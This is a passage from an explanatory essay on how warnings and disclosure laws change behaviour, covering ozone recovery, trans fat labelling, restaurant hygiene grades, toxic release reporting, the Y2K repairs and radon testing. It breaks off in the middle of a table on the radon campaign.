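By November 2026 the world had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the head of the Ozone Secretariat. The ozone layer takes much longer to recover, because CFCs stay in the air for decades. *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, published by the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), gives the dates from the 2022 scientific assessment by WMO and the UN Environment Programme. If current policies continue, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere.

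Some later estimates for Antarctica are less optimistic. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026), a radio news report, says researchers expect the hole to recover by the 2070s. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes research suggesting that recovery could take up to a decade longer because of space debris and rising emissions of feedstocks, chemicals that factories use to make other chemicals. The treaty's limits do not cover feedstocks. According to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), the next assessment's full report was due at the end of 2026.

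The size of the hole in any single year is weak evidence of how well the treaty is working, because weather also affects it. WMO (2026) ranked the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. NOAA (2026), the American weather and oceans agency, reported that the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of measurements. Unusually strong winds around Antarctica had enlarged the area cold enough for rapid ozone loss.

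The level of ozone-depleting chemicals is a better guide to recovery than the size of the hole. Their level in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen by about a third since 2000, relative to the level before the hole appeared. Paul Newman, who long led NASA's ozone research, estimated that the 2026 hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if the chemicals had stayed at their peak.

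### The return of CFC-11

In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, one of the two main CFCs, had risen by about a quarter after 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. In 2019 researchers used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace roughly half of the increase to eastern China. Investigators had found foam manufacturers there who used CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. The Chinese government stepped up enforcement, and by 2019 global emissions were back to about their earlier level.

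By 2012 the danger of CFCs was well known, and the treaty's 2010 deadline for developing countries, including China, to end production had passed. The warning and the ban were not enough to stop manufacturers who could save money by secretly breaking the law. Independent measurements exposed the breach, which did not appear in governments' own reports.

Detection still depends on where the instruments are. In November 2026 the treaty's members discussed adding monitoring stations in poorly covered regions, but could not agree on how host countries should run them or on stronger measures against illegal trade. Scientists have also found an unexplained gap between the reported and measured emissions of HFC-23, a very powerful greenhouse gas that the treaty also controls.

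## Disclosure laws that changed what producers made

When SC Johnson took CFCs out of its spray cans, it said so on the labels because it stood to gain from telling customers. Companies that still used CFCs had no such reason to mention them. Firms rarely volunteer bad news about their products, so governments sometimes pass targeted transparency laws, which make firms publish specified facts about a risk in order to change their conduct or their customers' choices. Legislators have applied these laws to packaged food, restaurants, factories, water suppliers and, more recently, companies that train advanced AI.

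A firm can comply with a disclosure law by publishing an embarrassing figure and changing nothing else. Unlike a safety standard or a tax, the law neither requires a change nor charges the firm for not making one. Fung, Graham and Weil, in *Full Disclosure* (2007), studied eighteen such policies and described the cycle through which they work. A firm discloses information. The people who buy its products, live near its factories or own its shares take in the information and act on it. The firm then works out why they acted and changes what it does.

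A disclosure policy fails if any step fails. American employers must give 60 days' notice before closing a large plant, but by then they have made the decision, and workers can do little to reverse it. Disclosure can also change behaviour for the worse. Shoppers may eat more cookies after learning that the brand is low in fat.

Firms sometimes respond to disclosure laws before customers do. Fung and colleagues point out that managers often try to predict how customers, employees or investors will react, and act first. *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) cites research on chemical companies that reduced toxic pollution before the public and press had responded to their reports.

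### Why a few readers can be enough

Suppose a company sells 10 million packs of a biscuit a year and makes 50 cents on each. A new law makes it print an unwelcome number on the pack. If only 3% of its customers read the number and switch to another brand, the company loses $150,000 a year. Changing the recipe would cost about $440,000 once, the figure American regulators used for a typical product. If the new ingredients cost no more than the old ones, the change pays for itself in about three years, and the other 97% of customers get a safer biscuit without having read the label.

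The same calculation shows where disclosure is likely to fail. If the biscuit sells only 500,000 packs a year, losing 3% of customers costs $7,500 a year, and the new recipe would take almost 60 years to pay for itself. Disclosure also has little effect if customers care only about price, or if every competing brand has to disclose the same unwelcome number.

### Trans fat and the 2006 label

Most trans fat in food came from partial hydrogenation, which turns liquid vegetable oil into a soft solid that keeps well and gives biscuits and pastry a good texture. Manufacturers used much more of this fat from the 1960s, when it seemed healthier than animal fat. Feeding trials later showed that trans fat raises LDL cholesterol, a major risk factor for heart disease. American shoppers could not easily avoid it, because food labels listed saturated fat but not trans fat.

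The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, petitioned the FDA to change the labels in 1994. The agency issued its rule in July 2003, and from 1 January 2006 manufacturers had to print the grams of trans fat per serving on a separate line. The FDA dropped its proposed footnote advising people to eat as little trans fat as possible, so the number was useful only to shoppers who already knew that trans fat was harmful. In a 2001–2002 survey, 46% of respondents called trans fat unhealthy, compared with 83% for saturated fat.

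FDA expected its trans fat labelling rule to work mainly by changing what producers made. Trans fat supplied about 2.6% of the calories American adults ate, and FDA's *Food Labeling* (2003) projected that the rule would reduce this by 0.0378 percentage points by the time it took effect. Changes to margarine recipes would account for 0.0359 points, or 95% of the reduction, and shoppers' choices for the other 0.0019. FDA deliberately kept both estimates low to avoid overstating the benefits. It assumed that shoppers would cut their intake by 0.1%, although the surveys it had reviewed suggested they might cut it by between 0.5% and 5.5%. The forecast is therefore poor evidence of how much shoppers actually contributed, but it shows that regulators thought the rule worthwhile even if hardly anyone used the label.

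The actual fall was far larger. CDC (2012) measured trans fats in the blood of 229 white adults from a national survey in 2000 and 292 from 2009, and found that levels had fallen by 58%. *Blood Levels of Trans Fats Among American Adults Fell from 1999 to 2010* (Restrepo, 2017) extended the comparison to adults of all races, allowed for changes in the population and its habits, and found a fall of 52.5%.

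Restrepo reports that a type of trans fat often found in hydrogenated oil fell by 58.6%, but a type often found in dairy products fell almost as much, by 51.3%. New recipes for margarine and crackers should not affect the trans fat in milk. Hydrogenated oil also contains some of the type found in dairy, though, which may explain much of that type's decline. People may also have changed their diets in other ways.

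### What manufacturers did, and when

Manufacturers began changing their recipes well before the trans fat labelling deadline. Van Camp, Hooker and Lin (2012), in *Changes in fat contents of US snack foods in response to mandatory trans fat labelling*, examined the ingredients of about 5,000 chips and cookies launched between 2001 and 2009. The share of new chips containing hydrogenated oil dropped sharply in 2003, the year of the final rule, and again in 2006 and 2008. Cookies changed later, with large drops only in 2006 and 2009, perhaps because they are harder to make without a solid fat.

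| | New chips | New cookies |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the share containing hydrogenated oil, 2001 to 2009 | 45 points | 42 points |
| Most common oil in 2009 | Sunflower | Palm |
| Saturated fat per 30 g serving, 2001 | 1.71 g | 2.26 g |
| Saturated fat per 30 g serving, 2009 | 1.49 g | 2.75 g |
| Share that could have advertised "0 g trans fat" in 2009 | 85% | 77% |
| Share that did | 55% | 23% |

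The last two rows suggest that many companies were not trying to win over health-conscious shoppers. Van Camp and colleagues think that snack makers were wary of such claims because customers buy snacks as a treat. These companies may mainly have wanted to avoid printing a bad number.

The table also shows a statistically significant rise in saturated fat in cookies, though the margin of error runs from almost nothing to about 1 gram per serving. Palm oil, which is high in saturated fat, appeared in 15% of new cookies in 2001 and 56% in 2009. The change in saturated fat in chips was small enough that it could be due to chance. Van Camp and colleagues argue that the new cookies were still probably better for the heart, because trans fat does more harm than the saturated fat that replaced it. That seems right for cookies that once had a lot of trans fat, but products that had only a little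 could have become worse for the heart.

### How much credit the label deserves

Companies had several other reasons to remove trans fat in the same years. In May 2003 a California lawyer sued Kraft to stop it selling Oreo cookies to children. He dropped the case within weeks, after heavy publicity and after Kraft said it was working to reduce trans fat. New York City voted in 2006 to restrict trans fat in restaurants, Philadelphia followed in 2007, and California passed a law in 2008. American news coverage of trans fat peaked in 2007, a year after the label appeared, and Van Camp and colleagues found that the coverage followed the local bans more closely than the federal labelling rule.

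Blood tests cannot separate the effect of the label rule from the effects of local bans, publicity and lawsuits, because people eat both packaged and restaurant food and the rule covered only packaged food. But the timing of recipe changes rules out local bans as the cause of the first large drop in hydrogenated oil in chips, which came three years before New York's vote. Publicity, lawsuits and the coming label might all explain that drop.

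Some reformulation would have happened without any law. According to *Molecular Approaches Reduce Saturates and Eliminate trans Fats in Food Oils*, margarine makers in the Netherlands and other European countries began reducing trans fat voluntarily in 1995 in response to research and public concern. In the United States, about 15% of margarine had already been reformulated by the time the FDA issued its rule. The label probably sped up this change and extended it to foods, such as crackers, that few people associated with trans fat.

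The label would also have achieved much less without workable substitutes. Manufacturers could use sunflower, canola or palm oil at once, and seed companies were developing soybean and sunflower varieties whose oil stays stable without hydrogenation. These new oils were scarce at first, but the label increased demand for them, which gave farmers and processors a reason to produce more.

### Why a federal ban followed

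By 2007, most of the manufacturers who found it easiest to change had done so. That year the Center for Science in the Public Interest found 360 products in large supermarkets that still had at least half a gram of trans fat per serving. *Trends in Trans Fatty Acids Reformulations of US Supermarket and Brand-Name Foods* (Otite, Jacobson and colleagues, 2013) followed the 270 that were still on sale in 2011. Of these, 178 (66%) had less trans fat than in 2007, and the average across all 270 had fallen from 1.9 to 0.9 grams per serving.

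These were the slowest to change, so the 66% probably understates how much of the whole food supply changed after the 2003 rule. But progress slowed, with average trans fat content falling by 30% between 2007 and 2008, 12% over the next two years, and only 3% between 2010 and 2011.

Technical difficulty does not fully explain the slowdown. Safeway, a supermarket chain, cut the trans fat in its own popcorn from 4.5 grams per serving to none, while a popcorn made by General Mills went from 5 grams to 6. Safeway had shown that the change was possible, but General Mills kept selling a product with a high trans fat figure printed on the box, evidently because not enough of its customers minded.

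A loophole in the rule also let manufacturers print "0 g" for any amount of trans fat below half a gram per serving. Of the 146 products that had reached that level by 2011, half still contained hydrogenated oil. Someone who ate four servings of such foods could take in nearly 2 grams of trans fat, even though the labels listed none.

Otite and colleagues suggested that the FDA could solve the problem by declaring that hydrogenated oils were no longer "generally recognized as safe", the legal status that lets manufacturers add an ingredient without prior approval. The agency did so in 2015 and gave manufacturers until June 2018 to stop using the oils in most foods. The ban covered restaurants and products with "0 g" on the label, and it protected shoppers who never read labels. By then it was much easier to impose because most large companies had already found other oils.

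### Do other food labels work the same way?

Trans fat may be an unusually favourable case. *A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors and Industry Practices* (Shangguan, Afshin and colleagues, 2019) pooled 60 studies of many kinds of food label, including calorie counts on menus. Labels reduced people's calorie intake by 6.6% and fat intake by 10.6%. They also led producers to reduce the trans fat in their products by 64.3% and the sodium by 8.9%, but had no clear effect on the products' calories, saturated fat or fibre.

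Producers responded much more than consumers did for trans fat, but not for food in general. The 64.3% figure for trans fat comes from very few studies and may include some of the effect of the bans and publicity of those years. One reason for the difference between ingredients may be that companies change what customers will not miss. A cracker made with sunflower oil tastes much like one made with hydrogenated oil, whereas a cookie with far fewer calories is usually smaller or less sweet.

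When producers don't change the recipe, the benefit of a label depends on readers choosing differently, and it tends to be small. A 2025 review from Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence, found that calorie labels led people to select about 1.8% fewer calories, or 11 calories in a 600-calorie meal.

### Restaurant grades and a finding that did not hold up

For years the best evidence that disclosure protects health came from restaurants in Los Angeles. Since January 1998 the county has required them to display in their windows the letter grade from their latest hygiene inspection. The grade is simple, and diners see it when they choose where to eat. Jin and Leslie (2003) compared Los Angeles with the rest of California and estimated that the grades reduced hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20%. Early research also found that restaurants with high grades gained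 revenue and those with a C lost it. Every step of the cycle seemed to be working, and Fung and colleagues rated the policy highly effective.

Winston (2008), in *The Efficacy of Information Policy*, doubted this. A deadly 1993 E. coli outbreak linked to the Jack in the Box hamburger chain had made restaurants and diners more careful about undercooked meat. New federal safety checks in meat plants began in 1998, the same year as the grades. Illnesses from several foodborne bacteria were falling across the country.

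A national trend alone could not explain Jin and Leslie's result, because it would have lowered admissions in the rest of California too. Winston's stronger point was that admissions in Los Angeles had been falling faster than in the state as a whole since about 1994, well before the first grade card. Jack in the Box was based in southern California, where a long lawsuit kept the outbreak in the news.

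Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) repeated the analysis in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, with more hospital records and new data on illnesses that doctors must report. The 20% fall disappeared. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck southern California shortly before Los Angeles introduced the grades, so admissions were unusually high beforehand and would have fallen anyway. The original method also showed the same apparent benefit in other southern counties that had not changed their grading.

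After the reanalysis, the best-known estimate in the field no longer supports the claim that disclosure made diners safer. Grades could still have a modest benefit that went undetected, because most people who get ill from restaurant food never go to hospital, which makes these illnesses hard to count.

Grades can also become uninformative. In an earlier study of more than 700,000 inspections, Ho (2012) found that almost every restaurant in San Diego received an A, so the grade rarely helped diners choose between them. Owners have much to lose from a B, and when a restaurant is one point short of an A, the inspector can easily avoid an argument by adding the point. If inspectors become more lenient, average grades rise without any improvement in the kitchens.

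### Toxic pollution and reported pollution

A 1986 law, passed after a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, created the Toxics Release Inventory. The law made American factories report each year how many pounds of each listed chemical they had released. Over roughly the next decade, reported releases of the chemicals on the original list fell by nearly half.

Few households used the data directly. Fung and colleagues note that people looking for a home seldom see it and that untrained readers cannot easily translate pounds of pollution into risk. But investors reacted quickly. In *Pollution as News*, Hamilton (1995) found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the government first released the figures, in June 1989. Konar and Cohen (1997) found that the firms with the largest falls in share price later cut their reported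 emissions more than others in their industries. The law also required a senior official to sign each report, and some executives said that this made them look at their company's total pollution for the first time.

Whether actual pollution fell by half is much less certain. Winston points out that for most of the chemicals, no public figures exist from before the programme, so nobody can check whether releases were already declining. Companies were also responding to stricter air pollution laws, and some of the listed chemicals were solvents they had to give up under the Montreal Protocol.

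The figures come from the companies, which often estimate their releases instead of measuring them. Fung and colleagues cite research on "paper reductions", in which a firm lowers its reported total by changing its definitions or how it estimates releases. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006) compared the reports with readings from government air monitors. For lead and nitric acid, large reductions in reported emissions did not match the changes the monitors recorded.

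Reporting thresholds can also create a fall in reported releases. A factory that uses a chemical generally has to report only if it uses at least 10,000 pounds in a year. Suppose a plant uses 10,200 pounds of a cleaning solvent one year and 9,900 pounds the next, and half of it evaporates each year. Its actual release falls by 3%, from 5,100 to 4,950 pounds, but its release in the inventory falls by 100% because it no longer has to report. Bennear (2008) estimated that this effect could account for as much as 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts.

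The inventory also measures releases in pounds, regardless of how toxic each chemical is. Journalists used the totals to name the "worst" polluters, which gave companies a reason to cut their heaviest releases first, even when smaller releases of other chemicals were more dangerous.

### Customers who cannot switch

Most households have only one water supplier, so drinking water is a useful test of whether disclosure can work when customers can't switch. Since the late 1990s, American water suppliers have had to give customers a yearly report on contaminants and any violations of safety standards. Large suppliers have to send it directly, while smaller ones may have other options, such as publishing it in a newspaper.

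Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The impacts of the "right to know"*, used this difference to study 517 suppliers in Massachusetts between 1990 and 2003. They estimated that the duty to mail reports reduced total violations by 30% to 44%, and the more serious health violations by 40% to 57%. Because the smaller suppliers serve as a comparison group, this is better evidence than the toxics inventory totals, though large suppliers could have been improving faster for other reasons. Customers could not switch suppliers, so managers were presumably worried about complaints, local politicians and the press.

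A violation only records that a supplier failed a test, and a supplier could sometimes avoid failing by taking more samples. Under the rules for coliform bacteria, a large supplier broke the standard if more than 5% of its monthly samples were positive. A supplier with three positive samples out of 50 had a rate of 6%, which was a violation. If it took 20 more samples and all were clean, the rate fell to 4.3%, which met the standard. In later work, Bennear, Jessoe and Olmstead found signs that some Massachusetts suppliers were taking extra samples to avoid violations.

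## The year 2000 computer problem: a technical warning that organisations heeded

The year 2000 problem, also called Y2K or the millennium bug, was the risk that computers that stored the year as two digits might confuse 2000 with 1900 from 1 January 2000. Programmers had warned about it since at least 1971, but most organisations did little until the mid-1990s, when they began to spend hundreds of billions of dollars worldwide on repairs. Few serious failures followed, and people still disagree about whether the repairs were the reason.

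### How the fault worked

In the 1960s computer memory was expensive, and much of the world's data sat on punched cards with room for 80 characters. Programmers saved space by leaving "19" out of the year. A program written this way works out the age of someone born in 1965 by subtracting one two-digit year from another:

in 1999: 99 − 65 = 34

in 2000: 00 − 65 = −65.

The second answer should be 35. According to Bowen (2015), a program that got such a result might carry on with the negative age or stop. Date comparisons could go wrong in the same way, so a bank card valid until 2000 seemed to have expired in 1900. Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, mentions a 104-year-old American woman who was invited in 1992 to join a class for four-year-olds because she was born in "88".

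Programmers had two main ways to fix the problem. The more thorough one was to expand every year to four digits, which meant changing the stored data and every program that used it. The cheaper one, windowing, left the data unchanged and added a rule for inferring the century. For example, a program might read 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019, and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. It would then correctly calculate that a person born in 65 turns 35 in 00.

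A window covers only 100 years, so windowing postponed some failures instead of preventing them. Unless someone has moved its window, the program above reads 2020 as 1920, and the old fault returns. Connected systems can also read the same date differently. If one system's window starts in 1920 and another's starts in 1950, the first reads "35" as 1935 and the second reads it as 2035. Thomas says nobody knows how many programs still have a window that is about to end.

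### Two decades of warnings

In a computing journal in 1971, Bob Bemer, a programmer who had worked for IBM, advised "extreme caution" with two-digit years. In 1979 he wrote that programs might fail in 2000 (Mulvin, 2020, *Distributing liability*). Cambridge University told its computing students about the problem from the mid-1970s.

Many specialists therefore knew about the fault, but they had little reason to fix it. Alan Greenspan, who chaired the US central bank in the 1990s, had written such programs himself in the 1960s and 1970s. He told Congress it had never occurred to him that they would last more than a few years. Capers Jones, a former software researcher at IBM, told Columbia Engineering that the company knew of the problem early. He said he paid it little attention until the 1990s because software had other date faults too.

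People who raised the alarm could meet hostility. In *The Millennium Bug*, Anderson (1999) describes working in 1986 at a bank that was installing new accounting software with two-digit years. His boss warned that the bank would have to start replacing the system within four years of finishing it. Senior managers answered angrily that the board had approved the plan and nobody could oppose it. The boss resigned, and the bank eventually spent a great deal of money on the problem.

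A British survey of 535 organisations in May 1995 found the same divide between technicians and management. In 70% of the organisations the computing managers were fully aware of the problem, but only 15% of senior managers were. The people who understood the warning mostly did not control the budget. Only 8% of the organisations had fully checked their systems. Awareness did not always lead to prompt action. In the 1980s Bank of America offered a plaque to the first employee who found a year 2000 fault, but it did not start repairing its programs until 1996.

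Waiting to fix a faulty program was fairly sensible in 1980, since a company might scrap it before 2000. By the mid-1990s, waiting was much riskier. Cards, insurance policies and loans now ran past 1999, so some systems were already failing. Large repairs also took years, including seven at the New York Stock Exchange.

### What made organisations act

The deadline could not be moved, so most companies aimed to finish their Y2K work by December 1998 to leave time for mistakes. According to The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*, Australia's Treasury pointed out that most economic disturbances come without a known date, whereas this one gave firms time to plan.

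Engineers could also show managers the fault by setting a computer's clock forward. When Chrysler did this at a car plant in 1997, the security system would not let anyone in or out, and the time clocks used for payroll failed. When a Swedish utility tried it in 1998, the computers shut down a nuclear reactor. A sceptical director could watch the company's own equipment fail, whereas people who worried about spray cans in 1975 had to rely on chemists' calculations. Tests could also reassure managers. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that about 83 used dates, and that only 4% of those, or about three, had a fault.

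Fear of lawsuits gave managers another reason to act. In July 1997 a Michigan grocer, Produce Palace, sued the maker of its cash registers, which could crash for hours after reading a card that expired after 1999. The case settled for $250,000. Gartner, a technology consultancy, predicted that claims worldwide might reach $1 trillion. The economist John Quiggin, an early sceptic about the problem, argues that liability made the response excessive. Quiggin (2005) argues in *The Y2K scare* that a manager who recommended waiting would get little credit for saving money but much of the blame if a system failed. A manager who recommended repairing everything ran almost no risk, because a quiet New Year would look like proof that the repairs had worked.

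The warnings increased this legal pressure, since a firm that had heard them could hardly claim ignorance in court. FindLaw's *Countdown to 2000* added that insurance is meant for unexpected losses, so if a firm knew of the problem, its policy might not cover the damage. Insurers also drafted clauses that explicitly excluded date failures, which would leave firms to bear the cost themselves.

Lawsuits do not explain the whole response. Quiggin argues that only English-speaking countries made a large, systematic effort, partly because their legal systems rely more on litigation. But the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) cites analysts who believed Denmark and the Netherlands spent about as much per person as the United States.

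Regulators and auditors brought the problem to the attention of company directors. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, reminded public companies that its anti-fraud rules covered what they disclosed about the year 2000. It also took action against brokers who failed to report whether they were ready. By 1997 most audit firms had warned clients that they could not approve accounts without evidence that critical systems would keep working, which was much harder for a company to ignore than a magazine article about computers.

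Large customers pressured their suppliers and partners. About 10% of the machines that read Visa cards could not handle cards expiring after 1999, so Visa prepared to charge banks monthly penalties until the machines were fixed. Many other organisations wrote to suppliers asking for assurances. Anderson, who sat on Cambridge University's year 2000 committee, found that the replies seemed "crafted by lawyers" and promised nothing anyone could rely on. So although fear of lawsuits encouraged repairs, it also made firms reluctant to share what they knew.

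Governments tried to improve the flow of information. In February 1998 President Clinton created a council under John Koskinen, who set up more than 20 working groups in which federal agencies and trade associations compared progress. In December 1998 the United Nations held a meeting for delegates from about 120 countries. Koskinen thought half of the delegates were not sure why they were there. More than 170 countries sent delegates the following June, and he said nearly all of them had begun a serious national effort by then.

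In October 1998, Congress passed the Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act, which limited the liability of companies that published information about their readiness in good faith. It also eased concerns that competitors would break antitrust law by sharing such information. The Y2K Act of July 1999 gave companies 90 days to fix a failure and capped punitive damages against small firms.

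The 1999 law also generally limited each defendant's liability to its share of the blame. If a court found a software company 10% responsible for a $1 million loss and a bankrupt installer responsible for the rest, the software company would owe about $100,000 under the Act. Previously, it could have owed the full $1 million.

Trial lawyers objected that firms with less to fear from lawsuits would have less reason to make repairs. Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the Senate committee, partly agreed. According to Alaska Legislature records, he said Congress should not consider anything that businesses could take as an excuse to stop repairs. The 1999 law came less than six months before the deadline, when much of the work was already under way, so it probably had little effect on readiness in either direction. The 1998 law may have helped more, but according to SCL's *Y2K Revisited*, Britain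 passed no specific legislation on the problem and British organisations still spent an estimated £20 billion. The other pressures arrived over the same few years, and nobody has separated their effects.

### What the repairs cost

The US Commerce Department estimated the American cost at about $100 billion. The federal government's share was about $8.5 billion. The Senate committee also reports estimates from Gartner, the research firm International Data Corporation and a Newsweek journalist, and Mulvin gives an earlier Gartner forecast of the worldwide cost.

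| Estimate by | United States | World |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | About $100 billion | – |
| International Data Corporation | $134 billion | $320 billion |
| Gartner | $150 to $225 billion | Up to $600 billion (forecast) |
| Newsweek journalist | – | $500 billion |

The estimates differ because organisations had no agreed way to count costs. Many multiplied their lines of program code by a price such as $1, although Thomas says automated tools eventually cut the cost to a few cents a line. Firms also replaced old computers that they would soon have replaced anyway. Counting the full price of the new machines exaggerates what the year 2000 problem cost, though the expense of buying them early should be included.

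### Why a quiet New Year proves so little

On 1 January 2000 the lights stayed on and aircraft kept flying. This would be expected whether the danger was imaginary or repairs had averted it, but many people concluded that the danger had been a hoax. This is an example of the preparedness paradox, in which heeding a warning prevents the harm that would have shown the warning was right.

A hypothetical calculation shows how little a quiet day can reveal. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a country's computers would cause a disaster if nobody repaired them, and that repairs would prevent such a disaster 95% of the time. If the country makes the repairs and nothing happens, the chance that the danger was real becomes

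(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 49%.

The quiet day has told people almost nothing. Now suppose that the country makes no repairs, and that if the danger were real it would have only a 10% chance of escaping disaster. If nothing happens, the chance that the danger was real drops to

(0.5 × 0.10) / (0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 9%.

The best evidence therefore comes from places that ignored the warning, if they depended on similar computers and did not benefit from other people's repairs. Much of the dispute is about whether such places existed.

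### Was the work necessary?

Quiggin's main example is Italy. Its official year 2000 body did not meet until February 1999, and the British and American press expected chaos. Italy had no more trouble than countries that had prepared for years. Quiggin concludes that most of the money spent elsewhere was wasted, and that organisations should have repaired only their most critical systems in advance. For everything else he recommends "fix on failure", which means repairing faults only after they appear.

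The claim that Italy did almost nothing is wrong. Goodwin (2000), in *Was Y2K a costly non-event?*, explains that a widely quoted figure of £1.6 million covered only the running costs of Italy's coordination office. Thomas cites estimates that in 1999 Italy spent about $97 per telephone line, compared with $195 in the United States. The estimates use telephone lines as a proxy for the number of computers, which nobody had counted. The full difference was probably larger, because the Americans had started earlier and spent heavily before 1999. Italy still seems to have managed with considerably less. Russia did spend very little, but it also depended less on computers, and some organisations there set their clocks back to an earlier year.

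Thomas argues that late starters benefited from the work of early ones. Once a manufacturer had written a correction for an American customer, it could send the same one to an Italian customer. Quiggin replies that if copying worked so well, Australia should have waited too. That is a fair criticism of Australia's policy, but not every country could have waited for someone else to find the faults.

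The sceptics have a stronger case when it comes to small organisations. Anderson surveyed the systems of Cambridge University, whose 150 or so departments, institutes and colleges ran everything from kitchens to particle accelerators. He reported that none of the faults found so far would have seriously harmed operations if the university had ignored them until January. If an electronic door lock failed, for example, someone could fit an ordinary one in half an hour. He concluded that a small business owner who did nothing was probably acting rationally. Anderson published this on 11 December 1999, before the outcome was known. But his conclusion depends partly on the work of manufacturers, who had supplied corrections for all the expensive equipment that needed them.

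The most frightening part of the warning, about embedded chips, was also badly exaggerated. Forecasters worried about these small processors inside lifts, pumps and factory machines because nobody could easily find or repair them all. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2% to 3% of the chips to fail. By the end of 1999, tests suggested a rate of 0.001%, so the earlier forecasts were two to three thousand times too high.

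Quiggin argues that people could have predicted this. Gartner had estimated that 35% of failures would occur during 1999, as computers began to handle dates in the next year, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Nobody reported the failure of a critical system in 1999, so the best forecast for 2000 was also none. This reasoning is persuasive for organisations that had made no repairs, but the lack of reported critical failures in 1999 proves little about those that had. Companies were also hiding small failures. In surveys before the new year, more than 70% said that they had already experienced some, but the public had heard of almost none. The fault was therefore widespread, but firms could often fix it without anyone noticing.

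Defenders of the repairs have good evidence about particular systems, since anyone can compare a program's behaviour before and after a repair. A manager at Sainsbury's, a British supermarket chain, said its tills and crucial parts of its supply chain would have stopped without the repairs. Britain's defence ministry found that its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would not have fired. These are the organisations' own accounts, and the people who spent the money had an interest in justifying it. But the cause of such faults was well understood, and the tests at Chrysler and in Sweden produced similar failures.

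Lists of what went wrong in January 2000 are less reliable. Thomas, who led the accountancy firm Deloitte's year 2000 consulting work, counts 15 nuclear reactor shutdowns. The Senate committee mentions problems at only one nuclear plant, which was abroad, and says they were unrelated to safety. When an American spy satellite system stopped processing data for hours, Goodwin treats the failure as an example of the bug, but Thomas attributes it to a botched repair. Thirty-two countries reported no incidents to an international centre, although reliable news services had described incidents in several of them.

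The best-documented harm came from a British hospital computer system that miscalculated the ages of pregnant women from January 2000. Doctors use a mother's age to estimate the risk of Down's syndrome, and 154 women received wrong test results. Some high-risk women were told they needed no further tests. At least two women had terminations because of the error. Nobody noticed until a health visitor in Yorkshire saw that an unusually high number of babies had Down's syndrome. The case shows why "fix on failure", which works for a cash register that freezes, does not work for a program that keeps running and gives plausible wrong answers.

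Overall, the evidence supports repairing the large central systems that handled payments, supplies and medical records, but gives much less support to checking every device in every small office. Nobody knows how much of the money went on unnecessary work. Leon Kappelman, a professor who served on several technical committees before the date change, told Slate in 2009 that 80% to 90% of it was well spent, while Quiggin thinks most of it was wasted. Neither could point to a proper accounting, because governments had closed their programmes within months without comparing costs and benefits. A National Academies study of the US Air Force's preparations suggested that few people investigated afterwards partly because no disaster had occurred.

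## Does a warning need a personal threat to succeed?

Most of the warnings that changed behaviour quickly concerned a danger to the people who heard them, or to their children. But two cases suggest that a personal threat is neither necessary nor sufficient for a warning to succeed. CFC emissions from American spray cans fell by about two-fifths before any federal ban, even though each person's precaution mostly protected other people. Most Americans have ignored decades of warnings about radon, a radioactive gas that may be collecting in their own homes.

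### What one person gains from a shared benefit

The hypothesis follows from the decision rule. If a precaution reduces a harm that N people share equally, the person who takes it receives only 1/N of the benefit. Someone who considers only their own interests therefore acts if

(total reduction in harm) / N > (cost of the precaution).

Suppose 2,000 households live around a lake, and fertiliser from their gardens feeds toxic algae. A household that switches to a cleaner fertiliser pays $30 more a year and reduces the total harm by $200 a year. Its own share of that benefit is $200/2,000, or 10 cents, so it has no selfish reason to switch. But if all 2,000 households switched, each would pay $30 more a year and gain $200.

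Concern for others changes the result. If a household values a dollar of benefit to its neighbours at w dollars, it switches when

0.10 + w × 199.90 > 30,

which requires w to be above about 0.15. A household that values its neighbours' dollar at 15 cents will therefore switch. If the cleaner fertiliser costs only $5 more, 2.5 cents is enough. A cheap substitute can thus make up for weak concern, which may be why some people gave up spray cans for the sake of the whole planet. The size of the group hardly matters to this calculation. With two million households around the lake, the selfish gain would almost vanish, but the threshold for w would still be 0.15.

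### Radon, a personal threat that most people ignored

Radon forms when uranium in rock and soil decays. It seeps into houses through cracks in the foundations, and nobody can see or smell it. According to *Comparing Communication Methods to Increase Radon Knowledge and Home Testing*, radon causes more than 21,000 lung cancer deaths a year in the United States, and one home in 15 has radon above the level at which the EPA recommends action.

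That level is 4 picocuries per litre of air. In 1986 the EPA estimated that a lifetime of exposure to it gives a person a 1% to 5% chance of lung cancer. For someone who does not know their home's level, the two figures together imply a risk of between 1 in 1,500 and 1 in 300. Laying a baby on its back reduced its risk of death by roughly 1 in 1,000, so the dangers are similar in size. The comparison makes radon testing look somewhat better than it is, since few people spend their whole lives in one house and repairs cost far more than a test. But a test kit costs only a few dollars.

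*Radon testing behavior in a sample of individuals* (1993) reported that under 6% of American homeowners had tested their homes for radon. Decades later, 82% of the country's housing units had still never been tested.

The best-documented campaign took place around Washington, D.C., in January and February 1988. A television station ran a series on radon, and 125 supermarkets sold about 100,000 test kits at half price ($4.75). *An Evaluation of Strategies for Promoting Effective Radon Mitigation* (Doyle, McClelland and colleagues, 1990) surveyed a sample of the people who had returned their kits, about nine months after most of them had tested, and estimated how many homes with high radon completed each step.

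| Step | Homes | Share of homes with high radon |
|---|---|---|
| Single-family homes above the EPA's level | 381,714 | 100% |
| Bought a kit | 24,811 | 6.5% |
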